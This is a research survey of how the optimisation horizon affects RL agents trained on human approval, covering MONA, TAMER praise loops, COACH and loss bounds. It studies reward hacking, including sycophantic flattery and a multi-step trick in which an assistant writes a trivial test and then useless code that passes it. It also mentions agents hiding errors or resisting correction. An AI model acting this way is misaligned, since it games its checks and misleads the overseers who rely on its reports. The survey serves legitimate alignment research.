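# How the Optimisation Horizon Affects the Safety and Performance of Agents Trained on Approval

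## What is an optimisation horizon, and what does it mean to train on approval?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a numerical score. The optimisation horizon is the number of successive rewards, counting the immediate one, for which an action gets credit in training. At a horizon of one, an action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it. At a horizon as long as the task, it also gets credit for results that took many further actions to bring about. The choice of horizon matters particularly when the reward is a person's opinion of what the agent did, because the agent can then raise its reward by influencing that person as well as by doing the task well.

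### Rewards, returns and credit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat to introduce the basic terms. The thermostat is the agent, the current room temperature is the state, and turning the heater on or off is the action. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many rounds, training moves the policy towards a rule that gets more reward. An episode is one complete run. A step is one action by the agent, ended by a reward or by a response from the environment.

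A heater takes time to warm a room, so an action now affects rewards that arrive later. RL handles this with the return, a weighted sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next action, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step into the future. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return over the whole episode.

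This sum determines how much credit an action receives. In REINFORCE, an early algorithm that *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) adapts for language models, the agent first plays out an episode. The algorithm then computes the return from each step onwards and uses it to weight the update for the action taken at that step. In the version that *GEM* recommends, actions with above-average returns become more probable and those with below-average returns become less probable. A reward left out of an action's sum therefore cannot directly reinforce that action, even if the action helped cause it.

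### Discounting and cutting off

There are two ways to shorten a horizon. One is to lower the discount factor γ, so that later rewards count for less. The other is to impose a hard cut-off, which counts the first *h* rewards at full value and ignores the rest.

Suppose a patient action leads to rewards of 1, 0 and 5, while a quick action brings 2 at once and nothing afterwards.

| Rule | Patient action (1, 0, 5) | Quick action (2, 0, 0) | Training favours |
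|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0 | 1 | 2 | Quick |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25 | 2 | Patient |
| Discount factor 1 | 6 | 2 | Patient |
| Cut-off after one reward | 1 | 2 | Quick |
| Cut-off after two rewards | 1 | 2 | Quick |
| Cut-off after three rewards | 6 | 2 | Patient |

A discount factor of 0 and a cut-off after one reward are the same rule, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call myopic optimisation in *MONA*. At other settings, the two methods treat later rewards differently. With a discount factor of 0.5, the distant reward of 5 is still just large enough to decide the agent's preference, which flips at a discount factor of about 0.45. A cut-off after two rewards gives that distant reward no weight, however large it is.

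Discounting gives no such guarantee. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance still adds about 5 to the return. An agent could therefore still learn to arrange a very large payoff for itself later on, though the payoff would have to be larger than it would without discounting. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the cut-off because it values nearby rewards highly and excludes those beyond the limit.

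A discount also favours speed, which a cut-off does not do in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with the environment answering "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. Agents trained with lower discount factors needed fewer turns, converging on the roughly 5.6 that binary search takes. Changing γ therefore changes both the optimisation horizon and the incentive to finish early, so an experiment that varies only γ cannot easily separate the two effects.

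### The optimiser, the judge and the task

The word "horizon" has more than one meaning in this literature. *MONA* uses it for the reach of the optimiser, as defined above. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses it for the number of steps in the task. People who speak of a far-sighted reward usually mean instead that whoever gives the reward has thought about the future.

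The length of a task, the number of rewards credited to each action, and how far ahead the supervisor looks can vary independently. Suppose an agent works through a research project in forty steps. The trainer may credit each action with only one reward, while the supervisor who gives that reward may be considering where the project will stand in a year. Alternatively, the trainer may add up forty scores from a supervisor who considers only the current sentence.

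In a blog post on the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah name the two sources of foresight. "Foresight-via-optimization" comes from summing later rewards, while "foresight-via-reward" comes from a judge who gives a higher score now to actions that look useful for later. In the example above, the second can replace the first. At a horizon of one, the patient action loses by 1 to 2. But a judge who sees that it will lead to the 5, and is content with how it gets there, can add 5 to its score immediately. The patient action then wins by 6 to 2, even though the optimiser still uses only one reward. If the judge cannot see why the action is useful, it gets no bonus and the agent learns the quick action instead.

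Approval that includes the judge's own forecast in this way is non-myopic approval, and MONA combines it with myopic optimisation. Such an agent learns roughly what its judge could foresee about the future, which excludes both brilliant and harmful plans that nobody understood.

A myopically trained agent can also behave far-sightedly without help from the judge. Language models first learn by predicting the next word, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people whose text they imitate were planning ahead. An agent built on such a model inherits those patterns. "Myopic" therefore describes how training assigns credit, and doesn't reliably predict how the agent will act.

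### Approval as a reward

The idea of steering an agent by a judge's opinion of its actions, instead of by their results, owes much to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Farquhar and colleagues credit his proposals for approval-directed agents as a source for their own method. Christiano's 2014 version has an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

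A goal-directed agent, by contrast, chooses whatever leads to the best outcome by some fixed measure. In chess, it plays the moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. The drawback of Arthur's approach is that an action must look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can perform. Christiano thought this was often worth accepting because an agent that is mistakenly given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, whereas an agent whose overseer rates carelessly will probably just do careless work. The scheme also doesn't make Arthur short-sighted in practice, since Hugh is supposed to rate actions by the consequences he expects from them.

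In Christiano's proposal, Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, which does not require RL. The proposal becomes a training method when the overseer's ratings are used as the reward, and the trainer then has to choose a horizon. Under Christiano's rule, Arthur picks each action for its own rating, which corresponds to a horizon of one. But a trainer can use the same ratings in ordinary RL, where an action also earns credit for its effect on later ratings. Arthur can raise those later ratings by doing good preparatory work or by making Hugh easier to please.

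Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent, which has a horizon of one, still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its current action will turn out well. It loses the incentive to influence future ratings, but even this depends on where the approval comes from. Approval may be a forecast, or it may be computed from what happened after the action, in reality or in simulation. The second kind, called outcome-dependent approval, can make the reward depend on later events even though it formally covers only one step.

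### Turns and tokens

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset and the model writes a reply. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scores the whole reply, and the episode ends. The reply does not determine the next prompt, so Lambert lists the horizon of RLHF as often a single step. A chatbot whose replies are each rated separately is trained myopically on approval across turns, because its third reply gets no reward for making the user happier with the fifth.

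But the model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token is an action, as in one common formulation, an episode runs to thousands of steps and the score arrives only at the end. RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1, so the score counts in full for every token in the reply. A training run with a horizon of one turn therefore has a very long horizon when measured in tokens.

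Whether to count steps in tokens or turns depends on when the agent receives feedback from its environment. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends with a reward or with a response that the policy could take into account. Neither arrives between two tokens of a reply. The same is true of agents that operate software. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the environment executes a command only when the command is complete, so the reward for a turn goes to its last token. The turn is therefore the natural step. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction formally. When the action is a whole reply, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit, in which an action affects only its immediate reward, while a multi-turn task is a sequential problem.

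Multi-turn RL gives a reply credit for what happens in later turns. Trainers then have to work out which turn affected the outcome, and which tokens within that turn, a problem that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls hierarchical. The reward is often sparse. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent alternates between its own outputs and observations from the environment, and receives one reward when the interaction ends. Cutting the horizon to one turn in such a task would leave every turn except the last with no signal, so myopic training needs a person or a model to score the steps in between.

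Some trainers treat an entire multi-turn interaction as a single action, mostly because this lets them use GRPO, a popular algorithm that suits single replies. Liu and colleagues point out that this formally turns the problem back into one-step RL. But the training is not myopic, because the final score reinforces every turn equally and the discount factor is in effect fixed at 1. Counted in turns, the horizon is the full episode.

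### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. It makes observed reward diverge from true performance, although people often call both "performance". Observed reward is what training measures and increases. True performance is how well the agent does what its designers wanted, and it requires a separate measurement.

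A single-step hack takes only one action. For example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, the chatbot praises it, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shortening the horizon does not prevent it, because the flattery and its reward occur in the same turn.

A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work together, none of which is enough alone. David Lindner, a co-author of *MONA*, described one to Filan (2025) in *43*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. An assistant first writes the tests for a program, then writes the program itself in a second turn, and is scored on whether the program passes those tests. Say the program should count something in a list. The assistant writes a single test, which checks that an empty list gives zero, and then writes a program that always returns zero. The test is correct and harmless on its own, and the program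 would fail any serious set of tests, but together they earn full marks even though the program is useless.

Ordinary RL reinforces the weak test because of the score the code gets one turn later. Myopic training, as Lindner put it, no longer passes future rewards back to the current action, so the test is reinforced only if whoever judges tests approves of it. The agent can still cheat in the program alone, for instance by hard-coding a separate answer for every test input, which is a single-step hack.

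Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on how the task is divided into steps. If the assistant had written the test and the program in one reply, the same trick would be a single-step hack, and a horizon of one turn would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make a step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. They argue for the approach on the grounds that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. Lindner told Filan that he expects multi-step hacks to be more severe and much harder to fix if long-horizon training becomes the default, though he declined to give a figure for how common they would be.

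How does the optimisation horizon change what an agent learns when its reward is someone's approval? Does a shorter horizon keep the agent from learning to manipulate the feedback, and how much does it reduce true performance?

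## How far ahead should an agent look when a person gives the reward?

People were training simple agents by hand years before chatbots, usually by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment, and researchers mostly gave these agents short horizons. Nobody seems to have noticed the pattern until Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected the discount factors, some of them by email because the original papers had left them out. The values ran from 0.7 to 0.99, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Even the 0.99 meant a short horizon, because that agent controlled a prosthetic arm and acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value.

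Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, used a discount factor of 0. A person watches the agent and presses keys to score its actions. People react late, so TAMER spreads each score over the agent's recent actions. It then fits a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Because the agent ignores later rewards, the problem reduces to supervised learning (fitting a function to labelled examples). However, the person has to judge the moves one by one. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn from someone who rewards it only for reaching the goal, and could find a route that the person had never thought of.

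### The praise loop

To find out whether human feedback would support this, Knox and Stone first reused data from 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to solve mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze the 19 reward models and trained new agents on them at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, stopping any run that had not reached the top after 400 steps. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent trained at 1 collected more predicted human reward per run than the agent trained at 0. The agents trained at 1 often did well early on and then got worse as training continued. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated the same circuit until the run timed out.

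Knox and Stone's explanation starts from the fact that people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly praise. When most moves earn praise, some sequence of moves that returns to its starting point will probably earn more praise than punishment, and an agent can repeat it for ever. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives no more praise. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and a plainer name for the circuit is "praise loop".

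Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every sensible move and the goal is three moves away. At a discount factor of 0.5, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while an endless loop of praised moves is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. At 0.9, the direct route is worth 2.71 and the loop is worth 10. The last column of the table shows a loop that earns half as much praise per move.

| Discount factor | Direct route (three moves) | Loop earning 1 per move | Loop earning 0.5 per move |
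|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The poorer loop earns a higher discounted return than the direct route once the discount factor, γ, exceeds about 0.79. A trainer could try to compensate with a bigger reward for the final move. To outweigh the fully praised loop, that reward has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough.

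The praise loop is a multi-step hack, because no single move in it needs to earn more reward than a move towards the goal. It involves no manipulation of the trainer, since the reward model's only inputs were the task state and the agent's action, and the agent therefore could not plan for a change in the trainer's opinions. Adding up honest but generous feedback was enough to make observed reward diverge from true performance.

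Knox and Stone point out a weakness in the mountain-car result. The 19 people had been teaching myopic agents, and trainers adjust to the agent they are teaching. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live at the discount factor under test. The agent was a simulated robot in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone plotted the success rates, and their significance tests correspond to all ten trainers' agents reaching the goal five times at a discount factor of 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1.

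The trainers tried to adapt. All of those in the group with a discount factor of 0 gave more praise than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and above gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of the robots that did. By the end, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one praise loop.

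### Removing the end of the task

A trainer can get rid of praise loops by punishing every move, but this is an unnatural way to teach and works only if every way of ending the task is good. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) removed the ending instead. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start, and the agent's sum of future rewards continued through the restart. In the worked example, the agent can now repeat the direct route indefinitely, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, while the loop earning 0.5 per move is still worth 5. More generally, adding the same bonus to every move now raises the value of every policy equally, so a trainer who is generous throughout no longer makes stalling more attractive.

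The agent in these experiments used VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's reward model and adds a planning method called value iteration. For each square, the program considers every possible move, adds the predicted reward for that move to the discounted value of the square it leads to, and stores the highest total. Repeating this over the whole maze carries information about distant rewards back towards the start, one square at a time. VI-TAMER swept through all 30 squares about 40 times between moves. This kept its plan close to the best one for the feedback received so far, so any failure probably came from the objective rather than poor planning.

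Knox and Stone tested the same five discount factors on 107 new trainers. At 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the robot to the goal five times, the highest rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The groups below 1 did not differ significantly from one another, so on the task people had taught, looking further ahead no longer did harm but had no clear benefit.

The benefits of a discount factor of 0.99 appeared when Knox and Stone changed the problem after training. They first started the successfully trained robots from ten squares off the usual route. Of the 19 robots trained at 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten, and success was less common at lower discount factors. The far-sighted robots may have explored more of those squares during training, which would exaggerate the difference. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route just short of the goal. Nine of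 the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. The myopic robots had learned which moves their trainers liked, while many of the far-sighted ones had also learned where those moves were supposed to lead. Knox and Stone were excited that such an agent might learn a far better policy than its trainer had in mind, but this could be a drawback for an overseer who wants to understand the agent's plans.

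### Why the problem came back

Sweeping through every state is practical in a maze of 30 squares but not in most real tasks, where an agent must concentrate on the states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER to test the effect of this. Before each move, it simulates many 40-step paths from its present position, so it updates its estimates for nearby squares much more often than for distant ones.

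Performance fell sharply when the discount factor was 0.99 and the task still never ended. Judging by the reported tests, all 22 VI-TAMER trainers got their robot to the goal ten times, but only nine of the 19 aVI-TAMER trainers did. The median robot first reached the goal after 250 steps with aVI-TAMER and 70 with VI-TAMER. Removing the task's endpoint made no significant difference to overall success with aVI-TAMER.

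Knox and Stone suspect that generosity was again responsible. Every estimate starts at 0. Because most feedback is praise, an update usually raises the estimate, so the program comes to rate squares near the robot above squares it has never updated. The robot then stays where it is, and the nearby squares receive still more updates. In maps of the estimates, many distant squares are still at 0, which fits this account. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) add that the trainer cannot comment on squares the robot never visits, so the robot has to reach the goal to get the feedback that would teach it to go there.

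In a further experiment with 59 trainers, they put a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Punishing every move is no longer a way out, since in a task with an ending it makes the pit the quickest escape. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and the number of trainers whose robots reached the goal at least ten times can again be worked out from the reported tests:

| Planner | Task never ends | Task ends at goal or pit |
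|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER (whole maze) | 11 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| aVI-TAMER (mostly nearby squares) | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

In Knox and Stone's experiments, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one when the task had an ending, probably because it was worse at finding loops that kept earning praise without finishing the task.

Knox and Stone also retested the 19 mountain-car models with the ending removed. Agents did better than before at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per run at 0.99. Performance was best at 0.7, but the advantage there over a fully myopic agent was small and not statistically significant. Above 0.9, performance was very poor. The learning algorithm in this experiment also favoured nearby states. Knox and Stone advised using myopic learning in applications and leaving far-sighted learning to research until someone solved the problem of local updates.

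Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, attempted a solution in which the trainer first steers the robot to the goal once. The agent uses this demonstration to build an initial reward model, which guides its exploration towards the right part of the maze. At discount factors from 0 to 0.99, agents that began with a demonstration needed less feedback. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, whose feedback was between 61% and 82% negative depending on the condition. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work with ordinary trainers, who give more generous feedback.

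### Feedback that already looks ahead

Adding up human feedback can go wrong because trainers are generous, but also because they may already look ahead when they rate a move. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 10, and a trainer rates each move by where it will lead. Every move on a three-move route gets a 10, for a total of 30, while a five-move detour to the same goal gets 50. An optimiser that also looks ahead counts the goal again at every move, so it prefers the detour.

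There is good evidence that people judge actions in roughly this way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with a virtual animal that tested whether people give feedback as a reward for the learner to maximise or as a comment on the action. Both experiments favoured the second account. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued for the same view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

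People's feedback also depends on what they have come to expect from the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a target quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The dog actually followed a script. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the forbidden area, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among those who had seen the dog cross the forbidden area, for whom the detour was an improvement, but −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

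MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, a standard quantity in RL:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive when an action is better than what the agent usually does. As the agent learns to take that action, V(s) rises towards Q(s, a) and the advantage shrinks to 0. If trainers' feedback reflects the advantage, this would explain why they tend to give less feedback as learning goes on, although fatigue could explain it too.

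Their algorithm, COACH, uses the person's feedback in place of an estimated advantage. Many RL algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards and then make actions with a positive advantage more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses feedback the same way as COACH in a deep-learning agent.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that required combining simpler skills. The trainer had taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, when the robot stayed still correctly, the trainer gave it a single reward and it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower estimate of the value of staying, which made moving forward the higher-valued action. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying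 more likely. The comparison used only one trainer, who was a co-author. It supports interpreting feedback as an advantage, but it doesn't test the horizon because TAMER was also myopic.

On the robot, COACH's horizon was longer than one, because it also applied each piece of feedback to earlier actions, with a weight that faded over time. For the ordinary reward and punishment buttons, the weight halved about every half-second. For a special "+4" button, halving took nearly four minutes, longer than any of the training sessions, so the trainer could in effect choose the horizon with each press. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH with this fading credit still converges if the feedback is exactly the advantage. The agent's later actions then have an expected advantage of 0 under its own policy, so crediting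 an earlier action with their feedback adds noise but changes nothing on average. This no longer holds if the trainer gives more praise than criticism overall, because actions that prolong the episode then collect extra credit.

The evidence that people give advantage-like feedback has broadened less than its influence would suggest. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still cites MacGlashan and colleagues for this claim and does not treat it as established for other kinds of training signal.

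### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The same confusion can arise when people compare two pieces of behaviour, as in RLHF. The usual method assumes that people prefer whichever piece collected more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this seems wrong. Every step in a task gives a reward of −1, and two agents each take two steps. One heads straight for the goal and the other wastes its moves. Both collect a total of −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first. If so, they are judging how far each action falls short of the best one available, and a model trained on their choices learns this shortfall, the optimal advantage, instead of a reward.

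With a perfect model, the mistake would do no harm. The best action in any state has no shortfall, so it scores 0, and every other action scores below 0. No loop can then earn a positive total. The action with the highest immediate score is also the best one over any horizon, so looking further ahead uses more computation without improving the choice.

Comparisons between pieces of equal length cannot correct one important kind of error in a learned model. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the training data do not determine where zero lies. If the scores around some loop are slightly too high, a far-sighted agent can repeat the loop forever and never finish the task. If they are too low around every loop, it ends the task as soon as possible, even when it ought to continue. The constant does not affect a myopic agent, because it compares only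 the actions immediately available to it.

Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that chose the action with the highest immediate score with agents that added up future scores. Performance differed in only 75 trials, and in 73 of these the agent that did better was the one predicted from the loops. The error sometimes helped the far-sighted agent by pushing it to finish a task it was supposed to finish. Adding some steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task to the training data moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but did not remove the bias. A program generated all the preferences on the assumption that people judge by shortfall, so the trials show what would follow from that assumption but do not test it.

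Knox and colleagues call the one-turn horizon of standard RLHF an unexplained decision if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to accumulate over a conversation. The horizon makes sense if the score is an advantage, because choosing the reply with the highest score is then correct, with no need to add scores from later turns. In that case, someone who wanted a model to learn from the long-term outcomes of its conversations could not safely do so just by raising the discount factor on the same scores. They would first need to recover a reward from people's preferences, and the known method for doing that is hard to apply to tasks as complex as dialogue.

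## How much performance does a short horizon cost in theory?

At a horizon of one, training rewards foresight only if the judge considers later consequences when giving approval, so the loss in performance depends on how well the judge forecasts them. If the forecasts are perfect, no performance is lost. Otherwise, the worst possible loss depends on the size of the forecast error and shrinks as the horizon grows.

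### What a MONA agent maximises

Farquhar and colleagues divide a MONA agent's reward into the immediate reward r(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the overseer's approval of that action. In every state, the agent should choose the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Ordinary RL has the discounted later rewards in place of the approval.

Let B(s) be the best expected return that any policy can get from state *s*, and let s′ be the state that follows the action (averaged over the possibilities if chance plays a part). Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal if it equals γB(s′), the discounted value of the best possible future after the action. They prove that a one-step agent with ideal approval does as well as the best possible policy:

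1. The best return from a state combines a reward now with the best future that can follow it. B(s) is therefore the highest value of r(s, a) + γB(s′) among the available actions.
2. The agent maximises exactly this sum. If it starts in state s₀ and receives r₀, then B(s₀) = r₀ + γB(s₁).
3. The same is true in the next state, so B(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²B(s₂), and so on to the end of the task. By then only the agent's own rewards remain on the right, so its return equals B(s₀).

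To give ideal approval, an overseer would have to know the solution to the task already. A more realistic overseer might know how well some expert would do. Let X(s) be the return the expert would get from state *s*, and let approval equal γX(s′). The expert's own action then scores X(s). The agent takes whichever action scores highest, so its score is at least that. Applying this at every step gives

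X(s₀) ≤ r₀ + γX(s₁) ≤ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²X(s₂) ≤ …

The chain ends with the agent's own return, so the agent's return is at least as high as the expert's, whereas a perfect imitator could only equal the expert.

The guaranteed improvement may be small. The same chain shows that the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible return is at most γ times the expert's. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, this guarantees a reduction of only 1%, though the actual reduction can be much greater.

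Suppose a task consists of two moves, with no discounting. The usual move always earns 1. An odd move earns nothing, unless it follows another odd move, in which case it earns 5. The expert always makes the usual move, for a total of 2. After an odd first move, the expert would still make the usual move next, so the forecast total is 1 and the agent chooses the usual first move instead. It never earns the 5, even though it would make the second odd move if it had already made the first. The agent misses good plans whose steps are valuable only in combination for the same reason that it misses multi-step hacks.

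The trainer could repeat the process, using the improved agent's prospects as the new approval. The first odd move would then score 5, and the agent would learn the plan. This is policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy. But it would make approval outcome-dependent, because approval would now depend on what the trained agent goes on to do.

### When the forecast is wrong

If the overseer's forecast F(s) is always within *e* of B(s), approval can overrate the agent's chosen action by up to γe and underrate the best action by as much, so the choice can be up to 2γe worse than the best one. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2γe/(1 − γ).

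Now let the agent plan *h* steps ahead, counting *h* actual rewards and using the forecast only for the state at the end. Discounting reduces the forecast's error to γʰe, so a plan is at most 2γʰe worse than the best one. If the agent carries out each plan in full before making another, it can make this mistake only once every *h* steps, and its total loss is at most

2γʰe / (1 − γʰ)

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, proved this bound on the assumption that a single policy is best for the next *h* steps from every state at once. Such a policy does not always exist, but the proof also works for an agent that follows each plan to its end. An agent that makes a new plan after every step has a weaker guarantee, 2γʰe/(1 − γ). It can keep dropping one wrongly forecast payoff for another, so the error can cost it something at every step. With a discount factor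 of 0.9 and an error of 1, the largest possible losses are:

| Horizon *h* | Agent completes each plan | Agent makes a new plan at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.53 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 6.97 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 2.43 |

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 at this discount factor. A limit of 18 is therefore uninformative, but one of 1.07 is a strong guarantee. More patient agents need longer plans to get a similarly low limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit for completed plans is still 18.9 at ten steps and falls to about 1.15 only at a hundred.

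Neither column exactly describes RL with a cut-off, in which each action has its own window of *h* rewards and the agent chooses later actions to increase the rewards in later windows. Both columns also give worst-case losses. The actual loss does not always fall as the horizon gets longer, and in some tasks an agent earns less at a horizon of two than at one.

The one-step limit cannot be tightened in general. Sun and colleagues construct a task with two rows of states, in which the agent can move to either row at every step. Each step in the top row has a penalty of 0, and each step in the bottom row has a penalty of 1. The overseer forecasts a future penalty of about 0.5 for both rows, but slightly less for the bottom row. No forecast is off by much more than 0.5, but the forecasts always rank the rows in the wrong order, so the agent moves to the bottom row every time. At a discount factor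 of 0.9, it loses 9.

Sun and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks, using forecasts fitted to recorded runs of an expert policy. One-step training did well on average in mountain car but learned very little on the harder tasks, such as making a robot hop or swim. Good performance on those tasks required a horizon of roughly 20% to 30% of the episode.

### Forecasts that make up for a short horizon

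Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon by discounting. They change the agent's reward to r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γF(s′) and its discount factor to λγ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is ordinary RL. At λ = 0, the agent maximises r(s, a) + γF(s′) one step at a time, which is the MONA objective with γF(s′) as the approval. Their aim, unlike MONA's, is to make agents learn faster, and they raise λ towards 1 during training so that the agent eventually stops relying on the forecast F.

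They divide the agent's loss into bias, from relying on the forecast, and regret, from failing to find the best policy for the simplified problem. A lower λ makes the problem easier to solve with limited data but can increase the bias. Their general upper bound on the bias is (1 − λγ)²e/(1 − γ)². In the example above, this bound is 100 at λ = 0, much looser than the bound of 18 from the simpler argument.

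The tasks in this analysis never end, like Knox and Stone's maze without an ending, so adding the same constant to every forecast changes neither part of the loss. Both parts depend on how the forecasts differ between states. In Cheng and colleagues' example, an agent moves along a corridor of ten cells. At λ = 0.5, forecasts of a randomly moving agent's performance led to the best policy, but forecasts of a short-sighted agent's performance did not. The random agent earned less than the short-sighted one, but the forecasts for it rose in the right direction along the corridor.

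The limit on the loss is much lower for cautious forecasts. Cheng and colleagues call a forecast "improvable" if, in every state, some action's reward and next forecast are together worth at least the current forecast. The expert's returns, X(s), meet this condition. When an improvable forecast is used at λ = 0, the loss is at most γ times the amount by which the forecast underrates the next state on the best route. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 1, the limit drops from 18 to 0.9. An overseer who consistently gives no credit for benefits she cannot foresee may therefore reduce the agent's performance far less than one who overrates some states and underrates others.

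On a simulated hopping robot, Cheng and colleagues got their best results with λ at about 0.95, and performance fell when they raised it above 0.98. Lowering the discount factor without a useful forecast did not help on the tasks where they tried it. Even with λ at 0.95, the horizon was much longer than one step.

### When a shorter horizon earns more

A short horizon can also increase an agent's return, because agents learn from limited and noisy data. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from experience how their actions change the state and then plan with that estimate. They asked how many policies could be optimal for a fixed reward if the task's dynamics were allowed to vary. At a discount factor of 0, the only such policy, barring ties, is to always take the highest immediate reward. The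 number never falls as the discount factor rises, and in a task with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to overfit by picking one that suits the noise in its data.

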